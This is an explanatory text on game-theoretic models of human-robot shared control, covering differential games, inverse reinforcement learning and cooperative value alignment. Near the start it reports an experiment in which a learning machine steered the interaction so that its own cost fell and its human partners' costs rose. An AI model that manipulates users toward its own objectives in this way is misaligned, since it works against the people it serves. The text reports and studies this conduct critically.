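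In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly adjusted its action to lower its own cost, at one of seven speeds. People's actions clustered around the Nash equilibrium at the slowest speed and around the Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader at the fastest, which was better for the human. A machine that reacts almost instantly is in effect a follower, and people found the leader's best action just by watching the bar.

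The third experiment favoured the machine, which tried pairs of slightly different policies, compared its own costs under each, and moved towards the one with the lower cost. It did this without estimating people's costs. By the last round, its average cost did not differ significantly from the lowest it could achieve, and people's costs had risen. In the second experiment, the machine instead estimated how people responded to it and chose its best policy given that estimate, and the result favoured the people.

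A robot with different weights can therefore prevail without overpowering anyone. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that such algorithms may need limits when a machine's goals conflict with those of its users. Their participants controlled only one number and couldn't see the machine, so the experiments don't show how easily a robot could steer someone who can watch it, complain or switch it off.

### Games that unfold over time

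A real wrist or vehicle has a position and a speed, and both agents correct their pushes continuously. The usual model is a linear-quadratic differential game. It is linear because the state changes in proportion to the current state and the pushes, and quadratic because the costs are squares. Let x now be a list of errors, such as the distance from a target path and the error in speed, and let ẋ be its rate of change:

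ẋ = Ax + B_h u_h + B_r u_r

The matrix A describes how the errors would develop if nobody pushed, and B_h and B_r describe the effect of each agent's push. The agents' costs are

J_h = ½ ∫ (xᵀQ_h x + u_hᵀR_h u_h + u_rᵀR_hr u_r) dt

J_r = ½ ∫ (xᵀQ_r x + u_rᵀR_r u_r + u_hᵀR_rh u_h) dt

The matrix Q_r is the robot's weight on errors, R_r is its weight on its own effort, and R_rh is its weight on the human's effort. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so each product is a single number.

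In the standard solution, each agent pushes in proportion to the current errors: u_h = −K_h x and u_r = −K_r x. The matrices K_h and K_r are the feedback gains, which say how strongly an agent reacts to each error. To find them, one has to solve two coupled Riccati equations for the unknown matrices P_h and P_r:

0 = FᵀP_h + P_hF + Q_h + K_hᵀR_hK_h + K_rᵀR_hrK_r

0 = FᵀP_r + P_rF + Q_r + K_rᵀR_rK_r + K_hᵀR_rhK_h

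where K_h = R_h⁻¹B_hᵀP_h, K_r = R_r⁻¹B_rᵀP_r and F = A − B_hK_h − B_rK_r.

P_h gives the total cost the human will incur from any state onward, and P_r does the same for the robot. In each equation, the last three terms are the cost the agent is incurring now, and the first two are the change in its remaining cost. The terms sum to zero because the remaining cost falls by whatever the agent incurs now. The equations are coupled because F, which describes how the errors develop when both agents push, contains both gains, so neither agent's best policy can be worked out without the other's.

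The simplest case has one error and ẋ = u_h + u_r. Let each agent have a weight of 1 on its own effort and none on its partner's. With weights q_h and q_r on the squared error, the equations reduce to

q_h = k_h² + 2k_h k_r

q_r = k_r² + 2k_h k_r

If both error weights are 3, both gains are 1. Working alone, the human would have a gain of √3 (about 1.73), so having a partner makes the human push less. If the robot's error weight rises to about 10.3, its gain rises to 2.75 and the human's falls to 0.5. The human now reacts half as strongly to the same error, although the human's weights have not changed. An observer who saw only the human's pushes might conclude that the human now cared less about accuracy.

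The solution gives a robot controller a rule for its own push in every state and a forecast of the human's push. The equations above assume the task goes on indefinitely. If the agents plan only a short way ahead, P_h and P_r change over time, and the controller calculates them backwards from the end of the planning period. It can then apply the first push, measure the new state and solve the game again.

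The controller needs the human's weights before it can solve anything. Varga (2024), in *Toward Adaptive Cooperation*, points out that this makes the design circular, because engineers choose the robot's cost function to suit the human's, but the human's changes in response to the robot's. Varga's method therefore re-estimates the human's weights and adjusts the robot's throughout the task. In a simulated road-maintenance vehicle, the human controls a mechanical arm while the automation steers. When the human's weight on the arm's error fell from 50 to 0.5, the human's gain on that error fell from 3.16 to 0.72. Automation tuned to the original weight would then be working with a human who corrects the arm's error much less strongly.

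### Robots that fight their users

Solving the game does not stop the agents from pushing against each other, since opposed pushes can be the equilibrium. This is a familiar problem in teleoperation, where a person guides a distant robot with a hand-held device that pushes the hand towards a planned path. If the person leaves the path on purpose, the device pushes back.

*SoftNash* (Inui and Ryu, 2025) reduces this conflict by adding a term to the robot's cost, τ(u_r − αu_h)², which penalises the robot for departing from a scaled copy of the human's push. In the speed-setting example with α = 1, the robot stops pushing at τ = 1 and pushes in the same direction as the human at higher values. At τ = 1, the human's cost falls from 0.89 to 0.50, while the robot's cost without the added term rises only from 0.22 to 0.25.

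Twelve volunteers followed a moving point in three dimensions for a minute at each of eight settings. Five of them show the pattern:

| Assistance | Average tracking error | Energy spent pushing against the user | Workload (0–100) | Sense of control (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 mm | 0 J | 65 | 6.4 |
| Conventional guidance | 9 mm | 0.053 J | 44 | 2.1 |
| τ = 0 (ordinary Nash controller) | 9 mm | 0.040 J | 44 | 2.7 |
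| τ = 2 | 9 mm | 0.012 J | 27 | 5.4 |
| τ = 8 | 14 mm | 0.014 J or less | 58 | 6.2 |

At τ = 2, the device matched the accuracy of conventional guidance with less than a quarter of the conflict, and people found it much less tiring. Most of the pushing under the ordinary Nash controller evidently did not improve accuracy. The study was small and lasted one session. The controller also took the human's push as given and did not solve the human's half of the game, so τ may need a different value once people have had time to adapt.

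Agents can also come into conflict over a rule that both must obey. In *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility*, Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025) simulate a human and a robot carrying a three-metre load, one at each end. They have to stay the right distance apart and keep the load clear of obstacles. Each rule adds a penalty to any movement that would break it. Usually both agents face the same penalty, but Pustilnik and Borrelli give the human a share α of it and the robot the rest. At α = 0.05, the human walked straight to the goal and the robot took a longer route. At α = 0.5, they divided the effort more evenly, but with an obstacle in the way, the human's path became so intricate that the researchers thought no person could follow it reliably.

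### Whose error and effort each agent counts

The outcome of a game depends heavily on whether the agents' cost functions include each other's costs. The table lists collaboration and the master-slave arrangement alongside Jarrassé and colleagues' other main categories.

| Behaviour | What the first agent counts | What the second agent counts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-activity | Its own error and effort | Its own error and effort | A device holds up a heavy tool while a worker guides it |
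| Competition | Its own error and effort, and its partner's with the sign reversed | The same | Arm wrestling |
| Collaboration | Both agents' error and effort | The same | Shaking hands |
| Master-slave | Its own error and effort (master) | The master's error and effort (slave) | An exoskeleton amplifies its wearer's strength |
| Education | Its own error and effort (student) | The student's error and its own effort (teacher) | A robot helps a stroke patient relearn a movement |

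Co-activity can look like competition because the agents may pull in opposite directions, but in co-activity neither is trying to hinder the other. Jarrassé and colleagues classify an arm-wrestling robot that beat a human opponent as co-activity, because its controller only reduced its own error and took no account of the opponent. The speed-setting example is also co-activity. Competition differs from collaboration only in the sign of the weight on the partner's costs, and Jarrassé and colleagues suggest this may be why people switch so easily between the two.

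In education, the robot is designed to limit its own effort. According to Jarrassé and colleagues, stroke patients improve when they try to move, but not when they can rely on the robot to move the arm for them. A robot that puts weight on both its own effort and the patient's error leaves as much of the work as possible to the patient, but steps in when the patient can't manage. A robot that put weight only on the patient's error and effort would do the whole exercise itself.

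In another simulation, two people rigidly attached to the same object had to move it two metres. In the master-slave case, the slave exerted 2.7 times as much effort as the master, measured by squared force over time. In collaboration, the two exerted about the same effort, and the object arrived sooner. A teacher exerted three-quarters as much effort as a hard-working student, but 3.6 times as much as a lazy one. The teacher's weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the student.

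In another simulation, the two agents ignored each other and aimed for different places. The stronger one dragged the object to its own target, and both kept pushing in opposite directions with about half a newton after the object stopped. The researchers say this involved the same kind of wasted effort, although it was not a Nash equilibrium.

### Too much concern for the other

Most people care somewhat about a partner's costs, though less than about their own. Psychologists describe the balance with an angle, θ, known as social value orientation. An agent with angle θ minimises

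cos θ × its own cost + sin θ × the other's cost

An agent at 0 degrees counts only its own cost, at 45 degrees it counts both agents' costs equally, and at 90 degrees it counts only the other agent's. At a negative angle, it prefers the other agent to do badly.

If both agents in the speed-setting example have an angle of 45 degrees, each pushes up by 0.2. Both end up better off than in the selfish equilibrium, with costs of 0.40 for the human and 0.20 for the robot. A larger angle makes things worse again:

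| Angle of both agents | Human's push | Robot's push | x | Human's cost | Robot's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 45° | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 71.6° | −0.78 | 1.22 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 1.69 |
| 83.7° | −3.76 | 4.24 | 0.48 | 14.4 | 18.2 |

At the larger angles, the agents swap directions. The human pushes the setting down to reduce the robot's risk, and the robot pushes it up to reduce the human's delay. Each gives its own effort so little weight that it keeps pushing harder to undo the other's help, and the pushes grow without limit as both angles approach 90 degrees.

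Calderone and Oishi (2024) show in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* that pushes can also grow without limit at intermediate angles. This happens in the example with a small change. Suppose an agent's own push affects its delay or risk in full, but its partner's push has only half the effect. The human's delay is then (1 − u_h − u_r/2)² and the robot's risk is (u_r + u_h/2)². The pushes grow without limit as both angles approach about 80.5 degrees, and at that angle there is no equilibrium.

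Calderone and Oishi's general result covers any two-player game with quadratic costs. They construct a matrix from the two cost functions and the ratio between the agents' levels of concern, then examine its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches space in certain directions. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the equilibrium stays within a bounded region as concern increases, but a negative eigenvalue can make it go to infinity at a particular level of concern. Each ratio has only a few such levels, but they are hard to predict without calculating them, and Calderone and Oishi warn that agents could reach one by accident while trying different degrees of cooperation. Real motors have limits, so in practice the two agents would push against each other at full force at such a level.

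When both angles are 45 degrees, the two agents minimise the same sum of costs, so their aims don't conflict. If each agent's cost is also strictly bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, the equilibrium stays bounded. But if each agent puts the other first, they disagree as much as two selfish agents do. A designer who wants a considerate robot should therefore check how considerate its users are likely to be. In the original example, a robot at 45 degrees paired with a selfish human stops pushing, which leaves the human with a cost of 0.50 and the robot with 0.25.

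### Whether people play this way

Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, tested whether pairs of people settle at Nash equilibria when the only payoff is physical effort. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the pair does best if both players cooperate, but each player gains by defecting. Two people sat side by side, and each used the handle of a robotic device to move a cursor forward to a target bar while a simulated spring resisted the movement. Touching one end of the bar counted as cooperation and touching the other as defection. The stiffness of each spring depended on both players' positions.

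All eight pairs drifted towards mutual defection, the Nash equilibrium, even though cooperation would have meant less work for both. When eight other people played both roles, one with each hand, they mostly cooperated. The payoffs were the same, so the difference came from one person bearing both costs instead of two people bearing one each.

A second game was closer to the speed-setting example. Two players moved a virtual mass to a target, but one could see only its horizontal position and the other only its vertical position. The least tiring solution was for both to pull diagonally. In four pairs, each player tended to pull along the direction they could see, at about 0 or 90 degrees, which wasted effort. People playing with both hands tended towards 45 degrees. The prediction held only on average, and individual pairs sometimes strayed far from it.

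These players could not see each other's hands and did not know how the game worked. Braun and colleagues note that people cooperate almost half the time in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where players choose between two labelled options. The lack of cooperation in the researchers' own games may therefore be partly due to how little the players knew.

People also respond to a partner's needs when they can see them. Sullivan, Buggeln and colleagues (2026), in *Involuntary feedback responses reflect a representation of partner actions*, had pairs steer a cursor that stayed midway between their hands. Each person had a separate target, either narrow or wide, and sideways errors mattered only for narrow targets. The researchers told participants that their success depended only on their own target. They made the cursor jump sideways and measured how hard each person pushed back between 180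 and 230 milliseconds later, which is too soon for a deliberate reaction.

When both targets were wide, people hardly corrected the cursor's jump. When only the partner's target was narrow, they pushed back significantly harder, though this didn't improve their own score. The same happened in a second experiment, in which the targets jumped instead of the cursor. Each experiment had 48 participants. Of four models, the one that best matched their behavior was a Nash equilibrium in which each person gives the partner's cost half the weight of their own, equivalent to an angle of about 27 degrees. The other models used a weight of zero or one, so the true weight is probably somewhere in between, but the result doesn't measure it.

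How pairs find an equilibrium is less clear. *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* (Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun, 2021) models the process as trial-and-error learning in which people also avoid straying from their average behaviour. Some games have several equilibria, and the weights alone don't determine which one the players will reach. *Computational joint action* (De Vicariis, Chackochan and colleagues, 2024) simulates two hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone or catch a more valuable stag together. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and in the simulations the pair's choice depended on how well each hunter could predict the other, so two agents with well-matched weights could still end up with the rabbits.

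### A wrist robot that plays the game

Hafs, Farr and colleagues have tested a controller of this kind on people more thoroughly than most. The wearer of their wrist exoskeleton bends the wrist up and down to keep a cursor on a moving target while the exoskeleton carries a one-kilogram load. A hundred times a second, the controller updates its estimate of the wearer's cost weights from the last quarter of a second of movement, solves the game for the next 1.5 seconds, and applies the first push of the solution.

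In the experiments, raising the assistance setting λ from 0 to 1 lowered the robot's weight on its own squared effort from 1.5 to 0.5 and raised its weight on the human's squared effort from 0.5 to 1.5, so the robot's cost always included both. Its weight on tracking error stayed the same. The controller fixed the human's weight on effort at 1 and estimated the human's weight on position error relative to it.

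**Experiment 1** tested whether the estimate responds to what people do. With λ set to 0.5, ten participants alternated between tracking the target for a minute and relaxing for a minute. The estimated weight on position error rose to a stable level in about 15 seconds when they were active and dropped quickly to near zero when they relaxed. The estimated weight on speed error was too small to distinguish active periods from relaxed ones.

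The estimate therefore reflects how actively someone is taking part. It doesn't necessarily measure how much they value accuracy, since people whose estimate fell to zero were following an instruction to relax.

Experiment 2 tested whether people settle into a consistent pattern. Twenty new participants completed ten trials, alternating between no assistance and assistance with λ at 0.5. With assistance, they pushed less, used their muscles less and tracked the target more accurately. About 74 percent of the variation in the estimated weight was between people and 26 percent was within the same person, so individuals had fairly stable styles. The human's and robot's pushes also became better coordinated from the first assisted trial to the last. Tracking accuracy did not improve, because it was already good at the start.

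**Experiment 3** varied λ. The same 20 people did two trials each at 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, in random order.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of raising λ |
|---|---|
| Human's push | Fell at every step |
| Robot's push | Rose at every step |
| Activity of the muscle that lifts the wrist | Fell at every step |
| Estimated human weight on position error | Fell, except that 0 and 0.5 did not differ significantly |
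| Position error | No significant difference between any two values |
| Speed error | Fell slightly |
| Coordination between the two pushes | Highest at 0.5 and 0.7, lower at 0 and 1 |

Raising λ alone thus moved work from the person to the robot with little effect on accuracy. People kept their individual styles at the lower settings. Those with a high estimated weight at λ = 0 also tended to have one at 0.5 and 0.7. This consistency disappeared at λ = 1, where the robot did most of the task and people became more passive and more alike. That may be ideal for someone who needs to get a job done, but it could defeat the purpose of rehabilitation. Hafs and colleagues propose starting rehabilitation patients with a high λ and lowering it as they improve.

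The researchers regard their results as compelling evidence that people control their movements in a way that resembles game theory. The results fit that view, but many of them also fit a simpler explanation. People who dislike effort will push less when the robot does the work, even if they know nothing about its strategy. The growing coordination in Experiment 2 is better evidence that people were learning how the robot behaved.

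The drop in the estimated weight is harder to reconcile with the model. In the one-error game above, the human pushed less when the robot did more, although the human's weights stayed the same. A controller that has the robot's cost function should account for this and estimate the same human weights at every λ. Since the estimate fell, either people cared less about accuracy when the robot helped more, as Varga's circular problem would suggest, or some other change lowered the estimate.

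Hafs and colleagues acknowledge that the model of the human is imperfect. Its predictions of the human's push were off by about 0.3 newton-metres on average, and were mostly too low. That error is not trivial, since the robot's own push could not exceed 2 newton-metres. The researchers think the model is probably off because it leaves out the random noise in human movement. They tested only healthy young adults, and people with spasticity after a stroke might interact with the robot quite differently. The task used one joint, and the controller knew the target's path in advance.

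An error in the estimate can feed back into the robot's behaviour. If the robot helps more and the person relaxes, a controller that takes this as evidence of a lower weight on accuracy will predict less effort from the person and make the robot do still more. In these experiments the process settled within about 20 seconds, at a point that depended on the λ the researchers had chosen.

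## Inferring the human's weights from behaviour

The wrist controller had to estimate its wearer's weights before it could predict the wearer's pushes, and a recommender in the search mission must likewise estimate the soldier's weights. Few soldiers could state their weight on health as a number such as 0.7, so the robot has to infer it from their behaviour. Inferring the weights that best explain an agent's observed choices is called inverse reinforcement learning.

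If soldiers never made mistakes, every choice would rule out some weights. Using the armoured robot at a site with p = 0.5, for example, would show that w is at least 0.667. Many weights usually fit all the choices, so Ng and Russell, who formalised the problem in 2000, needed a way to pick one. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, they looked for weights that made the observed behaviour beat every alternative by a margin. But people do make mistakes, and after a few there may be no sensible weights that fit every choice. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, treats a badly fitting weight as unlikely instead of impossible.

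### A belief over possible weights

The robot starts with a belief, which gives a probability to each possible weight. It also needs a model of how weights lead to choices. In the usual one, known as noisy rationality or the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of minus its cost:

P(a | w) = exp(−κ × cost of a) / sum of exp(−κ × cost of b) over all options b

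The costs are expected totals calculated with the weight w. The number κ is the rationality coefficient. At κ = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very high κ the person almost always takes the cheapest option. After each choice, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in w ∝ P(observed choice | w) × old belief in w

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The robot divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

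Suppose the recommender thinks the soldier's w is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, and that κ is 1. At a site with p = 0.55, entering at once costs a soldier with w = 0.5 2.75, and using the armour costs 5. The difference is 2.25, so this soldier uses the armour with probability 1/(1 + e^2.25), or about 0.10. For a soldier with w = 0.7, entering costs 3.85 and the armour costs 3, so the probability of using the armour is about 0.70. If the soldier chooses the armour without any advice, the recommender's probability that w = 0.7 rises to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.10), or about 0.88. If the soldier enters, it falls to 0.25.

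Some choices reveal little. At a site with p = 0.1, both kinds of soldier would nearly always enter, so seeing one enter lowers the robot's belief in a weight of 0.7 only from 0.50 to 0.48. The starting belief also matters. A robot that initially gave 0.7 a probability of 0.1 would raise it only to 0.45 after seeing the soldier use the armour at p = 0.55.

Bhat, Shi and colleagues use this method during the search mission. Their belief is spread over the whole range of w, and they take its mean as their estimate. In the two-weight example, seeing the soldier choose the armour raises the mean from 0.60 to 0.68. The corresponding threshold drops from 0.67 to 0.48, so a robot that acted on the estimate would change its advice at this site after one observation.

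### When the soldier follows advice

In the real mission the soldier chooses after hearing a recommendation, and may follow it simply because the recommender has been reliable. Bhat, Shi and colleagues model this with a number t between 0 and 1, the soldier's current trust. With probability t, the soldier does what the recommender advises. Otherwise the soldier makes up their own mind according to the noisy-choice model, which may lead to the same action anyway. If q is the probability of choosing the advised action unaided, then

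P(accept) = t + (1 − t)q

P(override) = (1 − t)(1 − q)

Suppose the recommender advises the soldier to enter the site where p = 0.55 without protection. Without this advice, a soldier with w = 0.5 would enter unprotected with probability 0.90, and a soldier with w = 0.7 would do so with probability 0.30.

| What the soldier does | Probability if w = 0.5 | Probability if w = 0.7 | Belief in 0.7 afterwards |
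|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides, trust 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Overrides, trust 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Accepts, trust 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Accepts, trust 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

The level of trust, t, doesn't affect what the robot learns from an override, because the factor 1 − t appears in the probability of an override under both weights and cancels when the robot compares them. In the probability of accepting, t is added under both weights, which brings the two probabilities closer together. At t = 1 they are equal and the robot learns nothing.

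Compliance therefore reveals little about a trusting person's weights. At a trust of 0.8, it takes about 15 acceptances at sites like this one to cancel the evidence from one override, compared with about three at a trust of 0.2. Overrides are also rarer when trust is high. A soldier with w = 0.7 would override this advice 56 percent of the time at a trust of 0.2, but 14 percent of the time at 0.8. So a recommender that people trust will be slow to detect that its weights differ from theirs.

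A robot that ignored trust would make a worse mistake by treating every acceptance as a free choice. It would lower its belief in 0.7 to 0.25 and soon conclude that the soldier shared its own view of injuries. The robot therefore needs a reasonable estimate of trust, t, which changes over the mission as advice turns out well or badly. Bhat, Shi and colleagues asked participants to report their trust on a slider after every site. Outside an experiment, the robot would have to infer both trust and weights from the same few choices.

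### A robot with no weights of its own

A robot that has learned a person's weights must still decide how to use them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that simply copying them can be absurd. If a person's behaviour in the morning shows a desire for coffee, the robot should want the person to get coffee, rather than want coffee for itself.

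Inferring the human's weights can be modelled as a game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward at every step. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which can represent the human's weights. The human knows θ, while the robot starts out knowing only how probable each value is and learns more by watching what the human does.

Since the robot has no weights of its own, any disagreement comes from its ignorance of the human's weights and should shrink as it learns them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with employment, where an employee has desires that the employer cannot remove. They argue that misalignment in AI arises entirely because the robot lacks information about the right reward. Their account fits a household assistant quite well, but not a recommender whose weights come from a commander, because learning the soldier's weights would not change the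 commander's orders.

The shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who needs paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. It has no further chance to learn, so its best choice maximises reward for the average θ in its belief.

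Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the human and one of each item is worth 1.00, so an expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then infer a strong liking for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the best joint plan, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. When θ is 41/92, a total of 92 staples is worth as much as 51 of each item.

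An ordinary inverse reinforcement learner would misinterpret this behaviour because it assumes that people act as if nobody were watching. It would infer that θ is exactly 0.5 when the human chooses one of each. The error does no harm in this example, but it shows that a good teacher may act in ways that violate the learner's assumptions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person who steers a robot around a grid before the robot takes over. In an expert demonstration, the person steered straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there. In an instructive one, the person also visited another good area, which taught the robot much more about the rest of the map. For 500 random sets of weights, with either 3 or 10 features, instructive demonstrations led to lower regret. However, the simulated person was an algorithm that used a model of how the robot would learn, which most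 people don't have.

A further test varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at intermediate values. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching the human. One that expects perfect behaviour also has trouble, because many different weights lead to the same perfect path.

Solving the game exactly is hard, but easier than solving most games with hidden information, because only the human's θ is hidden. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to reduce the computation by an exponential factor, and also allow for humans who are not perfectly rational. In their solutions to larger problems, the human still teaches and the robot interprets the human's actions as teaching. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) bases its solution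 on similar behaviour, using models of how people think about each other. These solutions all assume that the two players somehow reach matching strategies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a human to follow a plan, and leave open how the pair would find one.

### Weights and attitudes to risk

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human cares only about average reward. *Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems* (Capponi, Ghanadan and Stern, 2017) extends the game to players who also care about risk. The human and the machine face the same costs, such as the time and tolls of a taxi ride, and the machine has to infer how much the human minds each cost and how much they mind uncertainty about it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is the special case in which neither side cares about risk.

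A robot that ignores the human's attitude to risk can misestimate the human's weights. At the site with p = 0.55, a soldier with w = 0.6 who ignores risk would enter at once, because entering has an average cost of 3.3 and the armour has a cost of 4. But the health loss from entering has a variance of 24.75. If the soldier adds 0.05 for each unit of variance, the cost of entering rises to about 4.5 and the armour becomes the better choice. A robot that considered only averages would take the choice of armour as evidence that the soldier's w was higher than 0.6.

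The machine's objective also reflects an attitude to risk, since the type of person it serves is uncertain. Capponi and colleagues allow the machine to aim to serve the average person well, or to serve, say, 90 percent of possible people well. A taxi company that fears complaints might prefer the second aim, even if the average passenger gets slightly worse service.

### Learning how a partner prefers to contribute

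Some robots do have constraints of their own. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, imagine a person and a robot unloading a dishwasher. The person doesn't trust the robot with glassware. The robot can handle plates most safely, because they stand upright. The team's reward is a sum:

team reward = task reward + human's own reward + robot's own reward

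Each player's own reward depends only on that player's actions. Both players know the task reward and the robot's own reward, but only the human knows the human's own reward. As in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, both maximise a single total reward, but here the total includes the robot's preferences, which can outweigh the human's if they are strong enough.

The scale of rewards also matters when they are added. If all of the human's rewards doubled, the human would rank the jobs as before, but the team might divide the work differently because the human's rewards would count for more in the total. In their simulations, Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the robot a list of the possible reward values, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have. Their robot only had to work out which value belonged to which action.

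The robot built by Zhao and colleagues updates its belief with the noisy-choice model, assuming that the human expects it to make the best complementary move. One version then plans for the highest expected reward. Another also seeks situations where the human's next move is likely to be informative. They compared both versions with a robot that expects to be taught, based on *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, and with one that learns a single reward for the whole team without separating its parts.

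The simulated teams had to clear away three types of object, some of which needed both partners to lift. Each pair worked together for six rounds, and the researchers tried 100 random sets of preferences. Results depended on the partner:

- With partners who expected the robot to make the best move, the new methods did best, as one would expect, since their assumption was correct.
- With partners who expected the robot to move at random, they also did best, although none of the robots had the right model of the human.
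- With partners who deliberately taught, the robot that expected teaching did better.

This pattern held for both perfectly rational and noisy partners. Seeking information did not significantly improve results in the simulations, and the team lost some reward early on by doing it.

In a pilot study, five people each worked with all four robots for three rounds. In the last round, teams earned 86 percent of the achievable reward with the information-seeking robot, 72 percent with the simpler version, 62 percent with the robot that learned a single team reward, and 48 percent with the one that expected teaching. Five people are too few for a statistical test, and the researchers did not attempt one. Still, the low score with the robot that expected teaching is a reason for caution about methods that rely on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would demonstrate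 in order to teach, but people who have just met a robot may only be trying to complete the task.

### When people can see what the robots have learned

A person can correct a robot's mistaken belief more easily if they know the robot holds it. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 135 people in a game where a human commander sends three robot scouts across an unknown map. The scouts have four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. Only the commander knows how much each goal matters. In each round the scouts propose moves, the commander accepts or rejects each one, and the scouts update their estimate of these weights.

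When interpreting the feedback, the scouts assume that accepted proposals fit the commander's weights better than rejected ones, and that a helpful commander picks the feedback most likely to move the scouts' estimate of those weights in the right direction.

Yuan and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of 45. The first group saw only the proposals. The second also saw a short reason for each proposal, such as that it would save time. The third saw a full explanation, including each proposal's drawbacks and the weights the scouts were currently using. Participants also estimated those weights, so the study measured learning in both directions. The researchers compared rankings of the goals using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

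The scouts' estimates correlated with the true weights at about 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with short ones and 0.5 with full ones. If there are no ties, this means that the scouts ordered about 60, 70 and 75 percent of pairs of goals correctly. The learning algorithm was the same in every group, so the improvement must have come from better feedback. The difference between short and full explanations was not significant. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a deeper understanding of the scouts may have added little because the commander had only eight possible combinations of answers in each round.

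Full explanations helped people understand the scouts. From the middle of the game, people who received them estimated the scouts' weights more accurately than people in either of the other groups. Without explanations, people's estimates did not improve during the game, even though they kept watching the scouts act. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers note that the scouts always reached their destination, which may have made people trust them regardless of the explanations.

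Yuan and colleagues assigned each commander one of seven sets of weights, displayed on the screen, rather than using the commander's own values. This gave the researchers a true answer to compare with the scouts' estimate, but it also meant that commanders didn't have to work out what they valued. A correlation of 0.5 under these conditions is encouraging for such a short game, though about a quarter of the pairs were still in the wrong order.

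In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) consider a human who gets no such explanations. Earlier teaching methods often assumed that the human knew exactly what the robot believed. Here the human estimates the robot's beliefs by keeping 100 samples of what they might be and giving more weight to those that explain the robot's actions. In simulated cooking and navigation tasks, with no real participants, this method led the robot closer to the human's true preferences than three alternatives did.

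In their cooking task, Li and colleagues also varied the human's rationality coefficient. At 0.5, the human behaved so randomly that the robot's belief never settled. At 1, 5 and 10, the human's estimate of the robot's belief eventually became accurate, and did so sooner when the human was more rational. Yet the robot learned the human's true preference better at 5 than at 10, so the human can know exactly what the robot believes while the robot is still wrong. Li and colleagues think that highly rational humans may produce fewer actions that teach the robot.

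### When the weights are known and the reasoning is not

People who share control with a robot may also fail to think through how it will respond. Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) reverse the usual problem in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*. Their robot knows the task and its costs, and tries to infer how far ahead the human reasons.

The simplest human in the model ignores the robot. A more sophisticated one responds to a robot that expects the simplest human, and so on for five levels. In the speed-setting example, these levels match the human's successive replies on the way to the Nash equilibrium. During the task, the robot predicts the movement that each level would produce and assigns higher probabilities to the levels that fit the observed movement. It then chooses its push using all of these probabilities.

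In a simulated task of steadying an unstable system, this lowered the robot's total cost by 40 percent compared with responding only to the most likely level, and by 28 percent compared with averaging the stored responses. Most of the reduction came from the robot's effort, which fell by 86 and 79 percent respectively, while the human's effort rose by 4 and 8 percent. Whether this is better assistance depends on how much the human's effort should matter, and a tired user might think it isn't.

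The method can describe people only in terms of the five levels it has stored. If someone behaves in another way, the robot will find the closest mixture of levels, which may describe them poorly. This method takes the weights as fixed and estimates the mixture of levels, whereas the wrist controller of Hafs and colleagues assumes that the human plays the equilibrium and estimates the weights.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

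In the noisy-choice model, κ multiplies every cost, so doubling κ has the same effect as doubling all the weights. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when experts act more or less randomly than the learner assumes, their behaviour is exactly what a rescaled reward would produce. So a soldier who chooses very consistently may care intensely about both injuries and delay, or may just be careful.

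Making the weights sum to 1 fixes their scale but leaves κ unknown, and a wrong value of κ can distort the estimate of w. A soldier who uses the armour 70 percent of the time at p = 0.55 might have w = 0.7 and κ = 1, or w = 0.75 and κ of about 0.5. The soldier's choices at other sites can distinguish the two pairs, because a soldier with the first pair would be undecided at p = 0.43 and one with the second would be undecided at p = 0.33.

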